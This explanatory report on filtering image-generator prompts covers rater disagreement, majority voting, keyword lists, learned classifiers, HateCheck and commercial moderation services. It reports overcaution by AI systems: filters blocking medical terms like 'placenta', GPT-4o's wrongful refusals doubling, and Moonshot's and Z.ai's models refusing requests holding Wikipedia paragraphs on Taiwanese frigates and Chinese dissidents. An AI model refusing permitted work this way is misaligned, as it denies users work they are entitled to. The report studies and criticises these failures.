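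Small average differences between groups can still change the label of a particular picture. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five responses from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters were likely to pass. Saakyan and colleagues divided the raters into four broad cultural groups and compared 887 pairs. They found 123 (13.9%) that exactly one group probably considered unsafe. This figure is rough because some groups had only three raters for a pair, and any score above "completely safe" counted as unsafe.

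### Policy raters, and harm to whom

A majority of the policy raters called 24% of the DIVE pairs unsafe. Two trained safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, flagged 34% and 25%. The policy raters and both classifiers all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%), compared with under 40% of explicit and violent pairs. When Rastogi and colleagues took the diverse raters' most common score as the truth, the policy raters and both classifiers missed much of the bias. In the 2024 report, the diverse raters were sometimes more lenient than the experts and passed some violent images that the experts had flagged.

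The policy raters may have a blind spot for stereotypes, but they were applying a policy, and whoever wrote it may have chosen to allow a clichéd picture of a secretary. The comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two scores, which pushes their verdict towards "harmful". The team had no demographic data on the policy raters, so it couldn't separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

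The wording of the question matters too. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the two scores separately, both on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to me | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |

Every group thought others would find the pictures more harmful than it did, and the groups differed less when they judged on behalf of others. A company that asks "Would this offend people?" will therefore get labels that differ less between groups than one that asks "Does this offend you?" The first question doesn't specify which people, and raters who judged on behalf of others may well have had different people in mind.

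Wang, Díaz and colleagues tested whether women scored higher because so many of the sexual pictures showed women. They removed the 350 explicit and gender-related pairs, and the difference between women's and men's gaps hardly changed. Group averages are a poor guide to how people rate a single picture. For one pair involving a racial slur, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe.

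The raters' written comments show another source of disagreement. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", most raters marked the picture as violent, but some pointed out that the prompt said paint, and that without the prompt people would see blood. Their labels therefore apply to the prompt and image together. An image-only classifier trained on such labels has to reproduce the raters' judgements without the prompt they saw.

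### What a majority vote discards

When the majority of five raters decides the label, a 3 to 2 vote for "unsafe" produces the same label as a 5 to 0 vote. The classifier then trains on both images as equally unsafe, although two of the raters voted against that label for the first.

A majority vote also suppresses the view of any small group. Suppose a picture insults a group that makes up 10% of the rater pool, and everyone in the group sees the insult but nobody else does. A random panel of five will include three or more members of the group less than 1% of the time, so the picture will almost always get the label "safe". *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) raised this problem for hate speech, where the people a text targets may be a small fraction of its raters.

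Voting can also produce inconsistent labels, because different panels judge different items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example of two sentences with similar content, one labelled hate speech by vote and the other acceptable. A classifier trained on such labels has to fit a distinction that perhaps no rater intended.

### What an accuracy figure can mean

If we treat rater A's labels as the truth and rater B as the classifier in the earlier example with a kappa of 0.44, rater B is 90% accurate but has a recall of 50%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.50. Rater B may still be as careful as rater A. A classifier with an F1 of 0.60 on the same labels would match rater A better than another person does.

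Using a panel helps less than one might hope on contested images. If 60% of people would call an image unsafe, a random panel of five votes "unsafe" about 68% of the time, and two such panels would give the image different labels about 43% of the time. No classifier can predict which panel the company hired, so the limit on its measured accuracy on these images is well below 100%. A score far above that limit would suggest that the classifier had learned the habits of particular raters.

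Language models used in place of human labellers also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models as labellers on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and every pair gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples. If a company reports that its new classifier is 91% accurate and the old one was 89%, using labels from a different model could plausibly reverse the order.

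### Alternatives to the majority vote

One alternative is to train a model to predict the spread of opinion among raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes a model with a separate output for each rater. It matched or beat ordinary training on seven subjective tasks, and the disagreement among its outputs predicted real disagreement better than the usual measures of uncertainty did. The model built by Fleisig and colleagues predicts how individual raters would score a text, then estimates the view of the group the text is about. It was 33% better than their baseline at predicting the variance among raters. Both results are older and come from subjective labelling tasks rather than generated images. With such a model, an image service could send pictures with a wide predicted spread to a human reviewer, or block them only in an app for children.

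A company could also keep separate labels for separate groups. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of how models respond to prompts with images, uses different raters for different countries and languages. Its 12 raters in India, for instance, include four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, and they judge severity within their own cultural context. But four people can't represent a language community precisely, especially if they disagree among themselves as much as the groups in DIVE did.

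*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with one another rather than by demographics. Across 40 text datasets in 18 languages, this predicted labels better than majority voting. This grouping fits the finding that demographics explain little of the variation in DIVE, but it would be hard to tell users which group of raters had judged their picture.

It would be much cheaper if a model could imitate each group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model from Google. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention a group and 0.23 when it did. Even 0.23 is weak, and the improvement may have little to do with demographics, because only the prompt that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on text and concluded that the models don't reliably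 stand in for raters from different cultures, though fine-tuned models could help find the items that need a more varied panel.

Or the company can appoint a policy owner, a person or small team that settles disputed images and writes each ruling into the policy.

### The case for one policy and the case for many labels

A filter has to allow or block each picture, so somebody has to decide when raters disagree. A policy owner does this openly and treats similar pictures the same way. If a company keeps separate labels for different groups, it has to decide which labels apply to each user. It usually doesn't know a user's ethnicity or age, and few people would want a service that blocked a picture for one ethnic group and showed it to another. Blocking every picture that any group considers harmful would avoid that problem, but it would also block many pictures that most people in every other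 group consider harmless. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, who argue for listening to diverse raters, also say that evaluations based on a policy serve "essential regulatory and design purposes".

When raters follow a single policy, their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is right. They could all be trained to block a harmless image of a father on the bed beside his feverish daughter, and their kappa would be excellent. The policy owner is also unlikely to notice a stereotype that only the people it depicts would recognize, and training the same raters further would only make them better at applying a rule that misses it.

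I think it is better to enforce a single policy and check it against labels from diverse raters, but the evidence for collecting those labels is stronger for bias than for sexual or violent images, where DIVE's policy raters and diverse raters gave more similar ratings. The company would store every rating instead of only the majority's answer, and the policy owner would regularly review images that the policy allows but one group of raters consistently rejects. Some of those images will justify a new rule. The owner may decide to keep allowing others and can record the reason.

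## Filtering prompts with keyword lists

A keyword filter is the cheapest filter to build because it needs only a list and a short program, with no labelled images or raters. But it reduces the policy to a list of words, and the words in a prompt are often a poor guide to what the image will show.

### How the filter works

Take the prompt "Two WOUNDED knights resting in the snow!" and a list that contains "wounded" and "corpse". A typical filter goes through five steps:

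1. It normalizes the text by removing differences that don't affect the meaning. "WOUNDED" becomes "wounded", and accented or decorative letters become plain ones.
2. It splits the text into words at the spaces and punctuation marks.
3. It reduces each word to its base form, or lemma, so "knights" becomes "knight".
4. It compares each word with the list. If the list also contains phrases, it compares runs of neighbouring words.
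5. It blocks the prompt if anything matches. Here "wounded" does.

For the third step, the filter in NVIDIA's Cosmos video generators looks words up in WordNet, a lexical database of English, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. A lookup can turn "geese" into "goose", which cutting off word endings can't do. But words that aren't in the database, such as new slang and misspellings, reach the comparison unchanged.

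NVIDIA describes the list as its first line of defence, meant for explicit words. The second line is Aegis, a language model that NVIDIA fine-tuned to sort prompts into risk categories such as violence, weapons and harassment. Aegis comes in a strict and a lenient version, and Cosmos uses the strict one. After generation, the system classifies the frames and pixelates faces.

Aegis can catch harmful prompts that the keyword list misses, but it can't allow a harmless prompt that the list has blocked, because a single match on the list rejects the whole prompt. NVIDIA's testers probed each part of the system separately, but the company's description of these safeguards includes no error rates for the list.

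### Harmless prompts that match

Each of these prompts is harmless, and each could fail a keyword filter for a different reason.

| Prompt | Listed word | Why it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pancakes in a cast-iron skillet | kill | The letters occur inside another word |
| A watchmaker who has just wound a clock | wound | The word has another sense |
| A war memorial with poppies and no blood | blood | The user wants the thing left out |
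| A peace march with a banner that reads "Stop the killing" | kill | The word is part of a quotation |
| A labelled diagram of the cervix for a nursing course | cervix | The purpose is medical |

The false match on "skillet", which contains "kill", is the easiest to fix. The filter can split the text into words first and then look for "kill" as a whole word. But Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and German joins words into long compounds, so a service that covers those languages needs a more elaborate method than splitting at spaces.

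The prompt about the clock is harder to handle. Software that identifies parts of speech could recognize "wound" as a verb and reduce it to "wind". It wouldn't help with "blood orange" or "shot of espresso", where the listed word is a noun in both senses. The company can add exceptions for such phrases, but someone has to think of each one, usually after a user has complained.

Flagging the war memorial prompt is partly justified, because older image generators often drew an object that the prompt had ruled out. The banner prompt has become a more practical problem as generators have got better at drawing legible text, since people now ask for signs and posters with particular words on them. In the last prompt, the word "cervix" is unambiguous and the filter correctly detects the body part, but the prompt is harmless because of what the picture is for.

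### Harmful prompts that don't match

A keyword list misses prompts that describe banned content in words not on the list. Suppose a cat café runs an image generator for its customers, bans pictures of dogs, and puts "dog" on its list. Customers can still get a picture of a dog by asking for a "hound", a "*Hund*" in German, or a "doggo" in internet slang. The café can add these words, but it has to do so for every language the generator handles and keep up as slang changes.

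Then someone asks for "a furry animal that fetches sticks and barks at the postman". The picture will show a dog, although every word in the prompt is ordinary. The café could add "furry" to its list, but that would also block many requests for cats.

Image services have the same problem with clothing. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, and its sister service for anime-style pictures, niji・journey, let users list things to leave out of an image. niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?* warns that the service's "AI Moderator" rejects prompts that name clothes in this list. This makes sense because a person without clothes is naked. But a keyword filter couldn't catch these prompts without wrongly blocking many others, because "no" and "clothes" are both too common to ban.

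### What happens when the list grows

Adding a word to the list can turn an allowed prompt into a blocked one, but never the reverse. So a longer list never misses more harmful prompts than a shorter one that it contains, and it never blocks fewer harmless ones. How good the exchange is depends on the word:

share(w) = harmful prompts that contain w / all prompts that contain w

This share is the precision of a list containing only that word. A sensible company adds the words with the highest share first, so later additions are worse than earlier ones. The table uses invented counts to show how this might go for 10,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful.

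| List | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only terms with one, forbidden meaning | 50 | 5 | 25% | 91% |
| Plus words such as "blood", "naked" and "gun" | 110 | 300 | 55% | 27% |
| Plus words such as "bed", "knife" and "skin" | 150 | 1,500 | 75% | 9% |

The first extension catches 60 more harmful prompts but wrongly blocks 295 more harmless ones, or about five for each additional harmful prompt it catches. The second wrongly blocks 30 for each. Adding a term that people use only to request forbidden pictures would still block almost no harmless prompts, but there are few such terms, and most harmful prompts can be written without them.

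A list of single words can't filter some prompts correctly, however carefully the company chooses the words. For example, it can't enforce a policy that forbids pictures of teenagers with assault rifles but allows pictures of soldiers with them.

| | With a guitar | With an assault rifle |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager | allowed | forbidden |
| A soldier | allowed | allowed |

A keyword list can block the forbidden prompt only if it contains one of the prompt's words. Listing "teenager" also blocks the prompt about a teenager with a guitar, and listing "rifle" also blocks the prompt about a soldier. The problem is the combination of the two words, so no choice of words for the list gets all four prompts right.

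The company could write a rule that blocks prompts containing both words. This corrects the errors in the table, but it also blocks a prompt for a museum poster that invites teenagers to see an antique rifle. There are also far too many combinations for people to review. A vocabulary of 1,000 ordinary words contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. This is the main reason to use a learned text classifier, which scores the prompt as a whole.

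### Whose pages a word list removed

The most detailed figures on what a word list blocks come from a text collection, not an image service. C4 is a large set of English web pages that Google researchers assembled for training language models. They discarded any page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. As in Cosmos, one match removes the whole item. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list.

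The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The other 69% were not necessarily harmless, because C4's creators also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, and a page about politics can be hateful. The audit included a manual check of small samples of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". It classed 22% of the "lesbian" sample and 36% of the "gay" sample as non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these pages were about marriage or dating. By that standard, most of the removals in both samples were correct, but the list also removed a lot of ordinary writing about same-sex couples.

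The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned each page to a dialect, so the figures are estimates about the text, not its writers. The audit also did not measure how many removals in each dialect were mistakes. Still, a nearly sevenfold difference is hard to explain by harmful content alone. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and Dodge and colleagues point out that it is less offensive when those speakers use it.

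The audit's totals also suggest that the list removes longer texts more often, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the average removed page had about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, and the average surviving page about 430. If each word in harmless prompts had a one in a thousand chance of matching, independently of the others, the filter would block 2% of 20-word prompts and 18% of 200-word prompts. Someone who describes a scene in detail is therefore more likely to be blocked than someone who types a few words.

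The list was originally used to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. A wrongful block does little harm there, because the user can still type the word. When the list was reused to filter C4, a wrongful block removed a whole page from the dataset, and in an image service it leaves the user without a picture. A company that adopts a ready-made list also adopts someone else's judgement of how much a wrongful block matters.

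None of these percentages carry over directly to prompts, which are much shorter than web pages and about different things. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build collections of web text because people can express hateful or lewd content without any bad words, and because the meaning of a bad word depends on who uses it and where. These reasons apply to prompts too.

### Microsoft's additions in early 2024

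Microsoft has run an image generator under several names, including Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot Designer. When it launched the service in October 2022, Microsoft said it used both blocklists and classifiers, along with what it had learned from problematic searches on Bing. This combination makes it hard for outsiders to tell which part of the system blocked a given prompt.

In September 2023, for example, the service blocked "Julius Caesar petting a cat" and "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own, according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*. A list of full names could have caused this, but so could a classifier. The service also blocked Hitler and Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, so if it used a list of tyrants, the list was incomplete. Microsoft told 404 Media that it was taking "a measured approach" and might block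 prompts that could be harmful even if people didn't see them that way.

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to online groups that used Microsoft's AI tool Designer. Microsoft said its investigation had been unable to confirm that the images came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. After the images spread, Microsoft added protections to the tool, including stronger filtering of prompt text (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

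The March 2024 change is better documented, because reporters named the blocked phrases. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had tested the generator in his spare time, told the company about violent and sexual images in December. In early March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and showed his pictures to CNBC. Within days the service was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to CNBC's reporting, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Stuff tried the phrases and got the same result (*Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts*, 2024). International Business Times UK found that even a misspelling of "pro-choice" was blocked (*Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*).

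None of those phrases describes a harmful picture. "Pro choice" and "pro life" are what the two sides of the American abortion debate call themselves, but the generator had produced demons and monsters from such prompts. Microsoft stopped those images by blocking the phrases, which would also have stopped a student who wanted a poster for a classroom debate. Although the fault was in the generator, the student would have seen a message that the prompt might conflict with the content policy and that repeated violations could lead to suspension, according to Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*.

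The change also didn't stop other prompts from producing the same kind of image. Neowin reported CNBC's finding that a prompt about a car accident could still produce bodies with mutated faces. Microsoft could have blocked "car accident" as well, but that would have blocked prompts for road safety campaigns and insurance leaflets too. It could hardly have blocked every subject that the generator might turn into something gruesome.

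### Midjourney and the word "placenta"

Julia Rockwell, a data analyst in North Carolina, asked Midjourney for a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney rejected the prompt because the word "placenta" was banned. Rockwell looked for more banned words and gave her findings to *MIT Technology Review*, which reported that "cervix", "fallopian tubes", "urethra" and "sperm" were also banned, while "liver" and "kidney" weren't. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) recounts this and adds that Midjourney drew an antique stethoscope but rejected "speculum", the name of a basic instrument for gynaecological examinations.

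Midjourney said it kept its images to roughly the level of a PG-13 film, and it probably didn't intend to ban terms from women's medicine. Generators learn from web images that often sexualize women, so harmless words about women's bodies can produce sexual or violent pictures. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that developers were playing "whack-a-mole" with prompts. He thought companies should fix the training data, and that they banned words instead because it was quicker and cheaper. He said this led to "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

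In these examples, the list blocked a request for a present for a cell biologist but let through differently worded requests on the same medical subjects, which produced images containing nudity and injuries. People went looking for these cases, so they show how the list failed but not how often.

### What the two services use now

In the same article, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and wouldn't rely on banned words. The "AI Moderator" at niji・journey suggests that the company has at least partly made this change. But the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says in an undated guide that Midjourney bans certain words in prompts, so the list may well still be in use alongside the newer system.

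Microsoft's Bing Image Creator now offers DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and the company's own MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* describes "layered safety guardrails" that filter both prompts and outputs, along with content classifiers in the surrounding system. Microsoft may still use a word list to filter prompts, but it no longer relies on a list alone, if it ever did.

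### Where a list does well

In 2025, NVIDIA still put a keyword filter in front of a capable language model. Such a filter needs very little computation. Looking up twenty words takes a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, and with the usual data structures the time hardly depends on the length of the list. If the list stops a prompt, the service doesn't have to run the language model.

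A company can also change a list in minutes, whereas retraining a classifier means collecting new examples and testing the result. That speed matters when a harmful new term starts circulating or a newspaper is about to publish an embarrassing story. Microsoft had been hearing from Jones since December without withdrawing the product, but it blocked the phrases within days of his letter.

Adding a word to the list affects only the prompts that contain it. The company can therefore search last month's prompts for the word before adding it, and read a sample of the matches to estimate how many harmless prompts it would block. If 95 out of 100 are harmless, the word is a bad entry. Retraining a classifier can change the score of any prompt, so there is no equally small set to check.

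A keyword list also has an advantage common to written rules, which is that people can find its errors by reading it. Rockwell and the reporters had to try one word after another to discover that Midjourney's list treated "stethoscope" and "speculum" differently, but someone at Midjourney could have found this in an afternoon by reading the file. Midjourney's refusals also named the banned word, whereas Microsoft's message, as Stuff quoted it, said only that "something may have triggered" the company's guidelines.

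Keyword lists work best with terms that have a single meaning, such as full names. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. A list can enforce most of such a ban with few mistakes if it uses full names, because "Donald Trump" nearly always refers to the same man. An entry for "Trump" alone would also block requests for a picture of a trump card.

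A single meaning isn't enough, though, as "cervix" shows. The term also has to lack any acceptable use on the service in question.

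## Filtering prompts with learned text classifiers

A learned classifier scores the whole prompt, so it can block a picture of a teenager with an assault rifle while allowing a teenager with a guitar and a soldier with a rifle. A list of single words can't make that distinction. But the classifier learns to score from labelled examples, and it can pick up errors from them that a list wouldn't make.

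### From labelled prompts to a score

The simplest learned classifier gives each word a weight and blocks a prompt if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Suppose "teenager" and "rifle" each weigh 1, "guitar" and "soldier" weigh 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The prompts for a teenager with a guitar and a soldier with a rifle each score 1, while the prompt for a teenager with a rifle scores 2, so the classifier blocks only the last. Weights can also be negative. If "museum" weighs −1, the prompt for a museum poster inviting teenagers to see an antique rifle scores 1 and is allowed.

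Training sets the weights. The program turns each prompt's total into a score s between 0 and 1 and compares it with the label that people gave the prompt. The penalty is −ln(s) if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − s) if it is "harmless". A harmful prompt therefore gets a penalty of 1.61 if it scores 0.2, but only 0.11 if it scores 0.9. The program then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the sum of the penalties, and repeats the process many times.

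Adding up weights ignores word order, so "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" get the same score. Newer classifiers avoid this by starting from an embedding of the whole prompt, which a language model computes from the words in order. "Wound" therefore affects the embedding differently in a sentence about a clock than in one about a leg.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind. It trains two small networks on fixed embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The first network moves prompts with the same label closer together. The second computes a score from a new prompt's distances to its nearest harmful and nearest harmless neighbours. A threshold on that score separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

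In both designs, training reinforces any pattern that helps the classifier reproduce the labels. If a harmless word happens to occur mostly in harmful examples, training pushes the classifier to treat the word itself as a sign of harm.

### Identity terms in the training data

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

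The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The last column of the table applies the same sum to other terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
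|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

On this data, a classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right more often than wrong. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal that the classifier was relying on the word, because the test comments came from the same pages and had the same skew. Dixon and colleagues therefore built a separate test of 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", so that every group appeared equally often in toxic and harmless sentences.

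To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term down to the average. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They measured the effect with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the template sentences, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding 4,620 random passages lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The gain is small, but the comparison with random passages shows that it came from the choice of examples, not their number. Template sentences are also rather artificial, and Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, followed up with a large set of real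 comments labelled for the groups they mention.

Adding training examples corrects a lopsided sample only if the labels are right. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that several widely used datasets linked features of African American English to toxicity because raters were insensitive to differences in dialect. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. More tweets labeled by the same raters would have repeated the mistake, so Sap and colleagues proposed changing what raters are told about dialect and race before they judge.

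An image service that trained its prompt filter on such data could block "a gay couple cutting their wedding cake". A keyword filter would do this only if somebody had put "gay" on the list, where a colleague could see and remove it. In a learned classifier, the association is spread over thousands or millions of parameters, so people find it by testing the classifier.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test of moderation systems. The researchers interviewed 21 people from 16 organizations that work on online hate about what these systems get wrong, then wrote short sentences to test for each weakness. The test has 3,728 sentences in 29 groups, 11 of which contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Five trained raters checked every sentence. Their agreement was 0.93, far higher than people reach on difficult images, because the researchers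 left out anything debatable, such as jokes.

They tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a Google language model, which they had trained further, one on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The others were commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that each system did not flag.

| Harmless sentences | Example | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
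|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims." | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | A sentence that repeats an insult and calls it hurtful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
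| Reclaimed slurs | A speaker proudly uses a slur for their own group | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

SiftNinja looks good in most rows because it flagged very few sentences of any kind. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences, compared with 89.5% for Perspective.

Without HateCheck's harmless sentences, Perspective would appear to handle negation very well. It flagged 96.4% of the hateful sentences that use a negation, such as a claim that some group's lives do not matter. But it also flagged 96.2% of the sentences that deny hate, so it wasn't distinguishing between the two.

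Perspective did much better on swear words. It flagged all 140 hateful sentences containing a swear word and only 2 of the 100 harmless ones. A classifier can therefore separate hateful and harmless uses of the same word, though the harmless sentences may have been easy to classify because they seem to be ordinary complaints that mention no group.

Röttger and colleagues note that the two BERT models had the same design but made different mistakes, which suggests that many of those mistakes came from the training examples. The researchers expected that adding examples of negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs would help. Collecting such examples gets harder with each language a service supports. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the test to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

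### A word list on the same sentences

Röttger and colleagues didn't test a plain word list, but the sizes of their groups allow a rough calculation. Suppose a list contains every slur and swear word in HateCheck, and these words hardly occur outside the five groups about slurs and swearing. The list would flag all 284 hateful and 211 harmless sentences in those groups.

| | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
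|---|---|---|
| **The 495 sentences with a listed word** | | |
| Word list (calculated) | 0% | 100% |
| Perspective | 17% | 34% |
| **All 3,728 sentences** | | |
| Word list (calculated) | 89% | 18% |
| Perspective | 10.5% | 51.8% |

In sentences containing the listed words, the classifier distinguished hateful from harmless uses fairly well, which the list couldn't do at all. Across the whole test, the list missed nearly nine in ten hateful sentences because most of them contain no slur or swear word. Perspective caught most of the hateful sentences that the list missed, but it also flagged half the harmless sentences.

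HateCheck's harmless sentences are designed to cause mistakes, so this result doesn't mean the classifier would wrongly block half of all prompts. The list's 89% is also worse than it would be on real abuse, which probably contains more swearing than a test that deliberately keeps swear words in their own groups. The kind of error does carry over, though. The list correctly allows "No immigrant deserves to die" because none of those words are on it, while the classifier wrongly flags the sentence because it has learned what hateful sentences look like.

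### Five commercial services in 2024

Companies that don't want to train a classifier can rent one. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table gives the services' error rates on two sets of texts, each about half hateful. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments in which the hate is explicit, while the hate in SBIC is mostly implied through stereotypes.

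| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

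All five services missed more hate when it was implied than when it was explicit. Google's missed little of the explicit hate, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than from what the classifier learned. On a third set, ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones. But at the threshold used, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts.

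About seven years after Dixon and colleagues described this problem, Hartmann and colleagues found that it persisted. They took sentences that mentioned a minority, swapped in the corresponding majority term and compared the scores. The minority version usually scored higher. For "gay" the average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Sentences with terms for Latin American people, however, often scored slightly lower than their majority versions. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

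The researchers also read 928 texts that a service had wrongly flagged. Depending on the service, between 6% and 27% of these errors were neutral sentences that named a group, and another 6% to 9% were counter-speech. These shares don't measure how often a service wrongly flags counter-speech. In the texts that services had wrongly passed, cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" had often lowered the score, just as a word such as "gay" can raise it.

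The companies may have changed these services since 2024. The texts are online comments, which use group names differently from image prompts. Someone who types "a Muslim wedding" into an image generator is usually describing a picture, so a classifier trained on comments may do worse on prompts than these figures suggest.

### Language models as moderators

Newer services filter prompts with large language models, such as NVIDIA's Aegis and the model that checks requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT Images against a written policy.

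A written policy makes some of the errors above easier to address. A company can add a sentence saying that naming a group is not hate and that quoting an insult to condemn it is allowed. It should then run a test like HateCheck to see whether the sentence had any effect, because the model has also learned from ordinary text that mentions some groups with hostility more than others, and the added sentence may not override this.

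Language models also make errors. They often disagree with one another when used as labellers, and in OpenAI's test, wrongful refusals more than doubled when its GPT-4o chat model could also refuse image requests.

### Refused paragraphs from Wikipedia

People outside a company sometimes can't tell what kind of filter has blocked their request. In September 2026, Peter Potash published an experiment in which language models played a guessing game about the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with up to 1,024 paragraphs in a single request. Four of the six companies whose models he used processed the largest requests. The other two, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, refused them, citing high-risk or sensitive content without identifying which paragraph was responsible.

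To find the cause, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) repeatedly split the set in half and resubmitted each part. Three paragraphs triggered Moonshot's filter. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual whom the government purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The paragraph about Cheng also triggered Z.ai's filter. Potash stopped testing that filter once the remaining set passed, so Z.ai might have refused the other two as well.

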